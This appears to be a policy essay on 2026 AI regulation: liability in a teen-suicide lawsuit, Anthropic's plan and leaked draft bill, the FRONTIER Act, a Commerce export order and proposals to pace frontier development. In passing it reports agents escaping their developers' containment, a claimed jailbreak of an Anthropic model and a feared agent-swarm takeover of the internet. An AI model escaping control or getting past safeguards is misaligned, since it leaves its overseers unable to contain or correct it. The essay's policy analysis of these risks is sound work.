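OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. The company said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had risk factors before he began using it, and it also cited Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. In its filing, OpenAI also blamed Raine's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company also relied on limits to its liability.

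Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI, but his company was now using it as a defence against a bereaved family. Defendants usually list every plausible defence at the start to avoid losing the right to use it later, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. OpenAI could have left this one out, though, and giving up a possible defence would have been a fairly credible sign that it accepted responsibility for what its models write.

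The argument about unforeseeable use is weak. OpenAI's policies banned using ChatGPT for self-harm, and ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to seek help, so the company had foreseen the danger. The argument about misuse matters more for catastrophic risks. If a developer can avoid liability because a distressed teenager broke its terms of service, it should be able to avoid liability even more easily when a determined criminal misuses its model.

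On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, making many of the allegations that states had made against Meta over social media. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages, so they are not eight independent accusations. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

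California's lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents concerns something closer to the catastrophes that executives fear. OpenAI replied that every major lab had found the same problem. That may help it show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the escapes were unforeseeable.

### Amodei's position

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei took a clearer position on liability than OpenAI has. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability and that complying with regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. This rules out a shield like the one in SB 3444. He also rejected the view that liability alone ensures safety. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe, so he now accepts more regulation before harm occurs than his company did.

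Amodei wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", rather than face strict liability. If a jury in the blackout case blamed the gang for 80% of the damage and the developer for 20%, and the developer had to pay only its own share, it would owe $120 million of the $600 million. The gang probably couldn't pay the rest, so the grid's owner would bear most of the loss. If the developer had taken reasonable care, it would owe the owner nothing.

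This position mostly preserves existing law, so it adds little to what Anthropic might already have to pay. The main drawback for Anthropic is that it gives up the chance to bargain for a liability shield in return for accepting regulation.

Amodei also wrote that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". If he is right, he has a good reason to support strict liability, because it would seldom cost a careful company much and would make careless competitors pay without anyone having to prove they were careless. A careful company's main reason to resist strict liability is the risk of bankruptcy from a single attack it could not have prevented. A leader who thinks such an attack is likely has more reason to resist than one who thinks it is far-fetched, so Amodei's preference for a fault-based rule is not evidence that he exaggerates the danger.

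## Government power to block a model: the June 2026 order and Anthropic's draft bill

A blocking power would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, or take it off, before it does harm, whereas liability makes the developer pay afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal regulation in June 2026, but only Anthropic's included this power. Two days after Anthropic published its plan, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of the company's models.

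### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's blueprint, released on 2 June, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate frontier models before release, and would require developers to take part. This was a considerable change from March 2025, when OpenAI wanted cooperation with the government to be "purely voluntary". The company also accepted yearly outside audits and liability for severe harms with no general safe harbour, weeks after it stopped defending the Illinois shield.

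In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision. She pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release a model without a result if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI found that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to add safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, but could then release the model. Each developer would still have decided for itself what to release under OpenAI's plan, although OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

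Khan also worried that for a few years developers might face neither the state duties nor a working federal system. The blueprint would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then override state rules on the same risks. Congress can override a state law with one vote, but there is no agreed way to test for loss of control or measure recursive self-improvement.

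Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval to fly. He wrote that models should have to pass technical tests, and that the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Testing would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The tests could be run by a government agency or by private bodies that the government had authorised and inspected.

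Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which California's revenue threshold leaves out. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

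This proposal was much more demanding than SB 53, since a government that can reverse a release can cut off a company's main source of income. But Amodei required that the power be limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own plan.

The plan left some room for a weaker law. Anthropic repeatedly wrote that government should be able to "block or deter" a dangerous release, and a law that only fined companies afterwards would arguably count as deterring it. Anthropic also suggested that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. A company risks little by proposing a strict rule until lawmakers take it up, so the legal text Anthropic later drafted from the plan is better evidence of what it would accept.

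### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a licence to give access to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign citizen inside it, and would face penalties if it disobeyed. Late that night the company cut off every customer, Americans included, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign citizens.

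An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official also said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access, which returned on 1 July.

Obeying this order is almost no evidence of what Anthropic's leaders would willingly accept, because nearly any company would obey an order backed by penalties, whatever its leaders believed. A leader consents to a rule by supporting it while the company is still free to oppose it, and before anyone knows which company it will apply to first.

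The earlier request is more informative, because Anthropic could refuse it. If the official's account is right, Anthropic declined a voluntary pause at about the time it was asking Congress to let the government impose one. Declining looks bad, but it is consistent with the conditional support described in the first section, since the government was asking one company to hold back while its competitors kept selling. The account comes from a single unnamed official who had a reason to present the order as a last resort.

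Anthropic could also object to the order without contradicting its plan. Under the plan, a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety practices) would assess a model before the government blocked it. By the official's account, the order instead followed a claim by another company. The official added that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, which Anthropic could do little to speed up. Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order that kept testing voluntary and deliberately avoided licensing. Now Anthropic needed a licence that its competitors did not. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, so Amodei's worry about political favouritism was plausible.

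The episode is also relevant to the earlier debate over SB 1047's shutdown clause. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday and had switched off both models by the end of the night. Evidently, a developer that runs its models on servers it controls can carry out most of a full shutdown within hours, though SB 1047 would also have required the ability to stop training.

### The FRONTIER Act

Six weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have created a legal procedure for using this kind of power. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats cosponsored it. One of the cosponsors, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

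The bill grew out of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that wider package the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act overrides state law on fewer subjects than the draft would have.

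Its duties increase with a developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out as follows, with money counted over the previous three years:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
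| Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The bill's highest tier has the same gap as New York's amended law, because a laboratory that spent huge sums but had little revenue would not need a licensed evaluator. A Commerce official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it would be hard to extend the bill to cheaper models if they became dangerous.

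The evaluator's standard is also less strict than it sounds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially those who would bear the risk without sharing in the benefits.

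The bill's incident rules are stricter than SB 53's, because a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, a developer would probably have had to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The emergency power is the most important part for developers. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use:

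1. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
3. Every order must state its reasons and what would end it.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

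Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $137 million a day, so it might tolerate the fine, but its executives would be less likely to risk prosecution.

The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed giving a similar power to a different department, Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order emergency action and would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and lists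 no action after that. In September, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that only a Senate bill still being written by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027.

### Anthropic's draft, step by step

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have turned parts of the June plan into law, but it was weaker than the plan in several respects, and critics thought it was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

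| | Anthropic's plan, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | Government, if private bodies do the testing | Commerce licenses them | Nobody; they register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | "The government" | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Model's status during a dispute | Not specified | Can be suspended at once | Available until the court acts |
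| State laws on frontier safety | Override only with an equally strong federal law | Overridden | Overridden, and states may not suspend models |

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two thresholds, which come from California's SB 53, where they mostly determine what a company has to disclose. In a law that lets the government block models, they would prevent it from acting against a model that was certain to cause $900 million in damage.

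The risk also had to be foreseeable and imminent. The FRONTIER Act requires imminence too, but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That wording arguably covers a model that could help a terrorist today, even if no attack is likely for months. A judge who took "imminent" in its everyday sense might ask for signs that an attack was about to happen, and by then it could be too late to act.

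The biggest difference is that Commerce could not issue an order itself under Anthropic's draft. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from any evaluator's findings. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Judges reviewing an agency's technical findings usually ask whether those findings were reasonable. Under the draft, a judge would have to decide independently whether, for example, a model's advice on growing a virus was good enough to make the model dangerous.

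The draft also required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of blocking would favour the developer in a close case, even though a judge would be unlikely to ignore the danger, which Commerce would have to prove to get an order.

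Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and justify the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would leave the model available until a judge ruled. Which approach is better depends largely on how fast courts work. Suppose Commerce tries to stop ten models and is right about one of them. Suspending a harmless model for a few weeks costs its developer and users $2 billion, while the dangerous model would eventually cause $100 billion of damage. Suspending all ten would therefore cost $18 billion for the nine harmless models. If every model stays available until a court rules, the expected damage is $100 billion multiplied by the chance that disaster strikes before the ruling. Waiting for the ruling costs less if that chance is below 18%.

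A court that ruled within a day might therefore be the better safeguard, but if hearings took several weeks, the danger of waiting would probably be too great. The example leaves out the risk that the government would deliberately abuse its power, which is a reason to prefer the court. A government that can suspend any model for 45 days can also threaten to do so, and a company might give in to an improper demand rather than lose six weeks of sales. The case for suspending a model before a ruling is stronger when the possible damage is larger. If the model could cause $1 trillion of damage, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster before the ruling was below 1.8%.

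The court would depend heavily on evidence from evaluators, and the draft did little to make them reliable. Evaluators had to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act also requires. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The fee condition is a weak protection if the developer can hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

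Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also hire their own evaluators, but only licensed ones. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out.

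Both bills would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety laws alone. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order restricting frontier models harder to get than it is under existing law. Depending on the exact wording, the draft might have ruled out part of the court order that California's Attorney General sought against OpenAI a month after the leak.

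Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives the department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing evaluators, and requires it to review the framework requirements every year. The lack of such authority matters more when a federal law overrides state laws, because only Congress could then fix a mistake.

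Hashim, one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft, thought that it had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, and that it had ways to deal with models escaping containment and with automated AI research. Both are serious dangers, and models had already escaped containment that summer. Adding those provisions to the FRONTIER Act's licensing and emergency orders would make a stronger bill than either.

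### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics a few days after the leak. He said that members of Congress had wanted to see what the June plan might look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a draft with a small number of offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length and answers it point by point. Mowshowitz accepts that a bill a company circulates need not be its ideal, but thinks it still shows what the company is asking for.

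Cimino made a concession on preemption, promising new wording clarifying that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that the draft preserved state common law on liability, so victims could still sue for negligence. He offered to reconsider the thresholds, noting that they came directly from California law. Mowshowitz replied that those thresholds had always been a compromise, and that the Hugging Face attack had strengthened the case for lower ones.

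Cimino was less willing to compromise on the power to block models. He argued that such a substantial power needed safeguards against abuse, and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that nobody could use the power. He wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals.

Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. In his view, the government should be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards. The government had already done this to Fable 5, but in an improvised way that he thought had damaged relations with allies. He preferred a formal power with a quick route to court.

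Hashim read the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. That is plausible, since the June plan contained nothing about courts deciding without deference, and the Commerce Department's order came between the plan and the draft. But Anthropic had already asked for safeguards against political abuse in the plan, two days before the order. The draft also would not have protected the company from a repeat of the June order, because by Cimino's account it left export controls in place. The FRONTIER Act might not have either, because although federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the act, they could still cite some other national security reason.

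Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to explain as protection against an abusive government. If Anthropic feared that officials would use licences to punish it, it could have proposed an independent licensing board or minimum qualifications set in law. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. Anthropic had made that June plan its minimum condition for overriding state laws, and the October draft did not meet it.

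### Amodei had not read it

Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders often said sensible things about legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei then answered the critics himself on 7 December, saying in a post that he had never read the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he described the draft as less than a formal bill and said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

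He took responsibility for two mistakes: his team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and its preemption wording was too broad. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that he said he hadn't read the text because it was not a major effort to pass a real bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

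His example was SB 1047. In 2024 he thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, so he sketched several alternative structures for it, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He also said that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key part in passing the Illinois law. The post received nearly 1.9 million views and many angry replies, some accusing him of using regulation to hold back open-weight competitors.

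If Amodei never read the draft, it is weak evidence about his own beliefs, but it is better evidence about Anthropic, because the company's staff gave it to the congressional offices most likely to write a law. Those offices could have copied any part of it, even if Amodei did not consider it a serious effort. The draft's preemption terms would have displaced Illinois's audit law, which Amodei himself describes as one of the company's main achievements. Anthropic's lobbying in Washington therefore conflicted with its lobbying in the states, which suggests carelessness at least as much as a hidden plan.

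Neither of the two mistakes Amodei reportedly admitted concerns the court petition or the self-certified evaluators, the provisions that would most have weakened the power he called for in June. He published broader principles for legislation in November, but Anthropic does not appear to have released a revised bill by early December. He has promised to lobby in person over the coming months. The October draft will look like his staff's blunder if the next bill requires the government to approve evaluators and lets it suspend a model before a court rules. If the bill leaves both provisions unchanged, Amodei will have read them this time and chosen to keep them.

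## The calls to slow frontier development, September to December 2026

A government that can block one dangerous model still can't control how fast developers build stronger ones. On 28 July 2026, five days after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about that problem. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei among the first 1,134 signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The blogger Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety researchers, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

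The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request and described it as a call to prepare mechanisms that countries and companies could use later. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. After its June order against Anthropic, the government had also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

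Signing the letter committed an executive to almost nothing, but its request was sensible, because a leader who promises to slow down if rivals do needs a way to check that they have. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. By early September, OpenAI was writing that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

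### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models now. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He thought progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was July's OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

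He was also under pressure from his own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned publicly that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

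Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing, employee-like access. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

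Only the first step applied to Anthropic immediately. Amodei committed the company to it without waiting for rivals, and asked governments to require them to do the same. The second step required the whole industry to take part, and he noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to withhold products.

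Nolan reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic acted on this fairly quickly, agreeing in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

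Embedded evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they cannot make it slow down. Amodei called the step essential because outsiders working alongside a company's staff, as banking supervisors sometimes do at banks, could verify any later promise to slow down. The one step that Anthropic took alone in September therefore mainly reduced its secrecy and caused it inconvenience. The two steps that would have slowed its development depended on other people.

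### What the other leaders endorsed

Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and VandeHei and Allen wrote that Hassabis and Musk "backed the direction". Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, named Altman and Musk alongside Amodei as leaders who wanted more government oversight. Neither account reports that Altman, Hassabis or Musk accepted a duty when they responded to the essay, such as admitting evaluators by a set date, holding back a model, or supporting a particular bill.

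The difference matters because even a leader who intends to race gives up little by agreeing with a direction. As the first section's payoff table shows, even a company that races gains if its rival pauses, and speaking favorably about pacing is one way to encourage the rival to pause. The endorsements were useful mainly because they put all four men on record, which makes it more awkward for any of them to oppose a law that does what they said they wanted.

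Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The leading developers also signed the voluntary White House accord, which recommends industry-wide measures similar to embedding evaluators.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

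- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and independent audits
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

He also suggested that the government should have the authority to block training or releases. He had wanted it to have the power to block or reverse releases since June, but a power over training would apply before a developer had a model to sell.

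The speed limit is the most novel part. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end, each model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thought this might soon be possible and that no company should do it. A law therefore has to draw a line between the two, and he proposed using a waiting period to do so.

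For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", the rule would bar anyone from using that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. As described, the rule would restrict only that use, so the developer could apparently still sell the model, study it, use it for safety research, and continue capabilities research with older models.

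A legislator would have to decide what counts as a significant improvement, which is difficult because a developer might avoid the wait by making many small ones. The law would also have to separate research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable, but a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably does both. Embedded evaluators could help with these problems, which may be why Amodei wants them in the same law.

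### What Anthropic did without a law

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would adopt a shorter version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step, and said the period might grow.

He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including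 alignment. Amodei said that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Customers could keep using the existing models.

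### What each measure costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A rough calculation suggests that he is right about the delay, but that the 14-day wait is very small.

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by 90 days, and each new model lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 60-day wait, the researchers do 60 days of work with the old model. The same work would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back 20 days. By the same reasoning, a 14-day wait sets them back a little under 5 days.

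| Measure (illustrative) | Delay | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted alone | About 5 days per model | 5% |
| 60-day wait, adopted alone | 20 days per model | 22% |
| 90-day wait, adopted alone | 30 days per model | 33% |
| Six-week delay to training, taken alone | About 42 days, once | 47% |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required of every American developer | 20 to 30 days per model | Close to none against American rivals |

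The waits would set a company back further if new models sped up research more. If each one doubled the researchers' speed, a 60-day wait would set the company back 30 days and a 14-day wait 7 days. The delays also recur with every model, so in the earlier case a company that kept up a 60-day wait alone would use up its whole lead in about five models, compared with about nineteen for a 14-day wait. This is a fairly good reason to want a law before accepting the longer period, but it does little to justify stopping at 14 days, because in the same case a 30-day wait would have set the company back only 10 days per model.

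The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Investors did not seem to expect lasting damage from the delays he announced, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although other factors may have contributed to the rise.

By this reasoning, the six-week delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed without being forced to. The delay used up perhaps half of a plausible lead and took skilled people away from making models more capable. But a company can describe a delay it needed anyway as a safety measure, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether training could have started in November, though embedded evaluators might be able to tell.

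### How much time the waits would buy

A law that bound every developer would avoid the problem of lost leads, so its value depends on how long it delays the most dangerous systems. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

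The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar figure for the 14-day wait with a simpler calculation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Allowing for the research that would continue, as in the table, reduces this to 28 days. The same method gives 120 days for a 60-day wait, which is close to Gould and Bostock's result, though the match is partly luck.

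Either way, the wait is well under a year. At the rate Gould and Bostock found for the 60-day wait, each day of waiting produces about 2.1 days of delay, so a full year of delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait might be even longer, because the shorter wait in their results produced more delay per day.

Amodei has a partial answer. He proposed the wait of 60 to 90 days only as a starting point, and as one of five principles. He also called it a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The wait can be worth having even if it adds little to the total time, because it gives people a chance to examine each new model before it starts changing the next one. But if the aim is an extra year or two, most of that time has to come from his fifth principle or from the agency's power to lengthen the wait.

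### The OpenAI memo

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

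*People must remain in control of the future*, by the education researcher Downes (2026), quotes the memo's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

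OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing each next word from ten equally likely options, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". One advantage is that it is a single number a developer can calculate early. But two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities, because later training also teaches models to carry out long tasks. Language models also predict text better than people do, so the score doesn't directly measure how far a model is ahead of people in ways that matter for control.

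On paper, OpenAI's second principle is stricter than Amodei's 60-day wait. It would require a developer without good enough safeguards to stay below the threshold until it had them, which amounts to a pause for that developer. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could go ahead after 60 days even if it had learned nothing, unless the agency or another part of the law stopped it.

But the memo is much vaguer about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the penalty for breaking a limit would be. Downes thought the memo amounted to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did commit itself to a principle that critics can quote later, but without those details a developer could not yet break the obligation. Brockman has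 also given millions to a political network that wants light regulation, which is compatible with the memo if he prefers an agreement among companies to a strict law.

The one real sacrifice OpenAI reported was a pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". How much weight it deserves depends on how long it lasted, since a one-week stop would have been a much smaller sacrifice than Anthropic's six-week one. The escape also gave OpenAI a practical reason to stop, whatever its leaders believed about extinction.

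### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Hassabis also spoke on 30 November, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". This is consistent with his answer at Davos, where he said he would accept a pause if the whole world joined in. His endorsement places no new duty on Google, and nearly every government and company could sign a pact containing only the principle of human control.

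That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". He was saying that companies can't manage alone, but a law could require almost nothing of Microsoft and still satisfy his statement.

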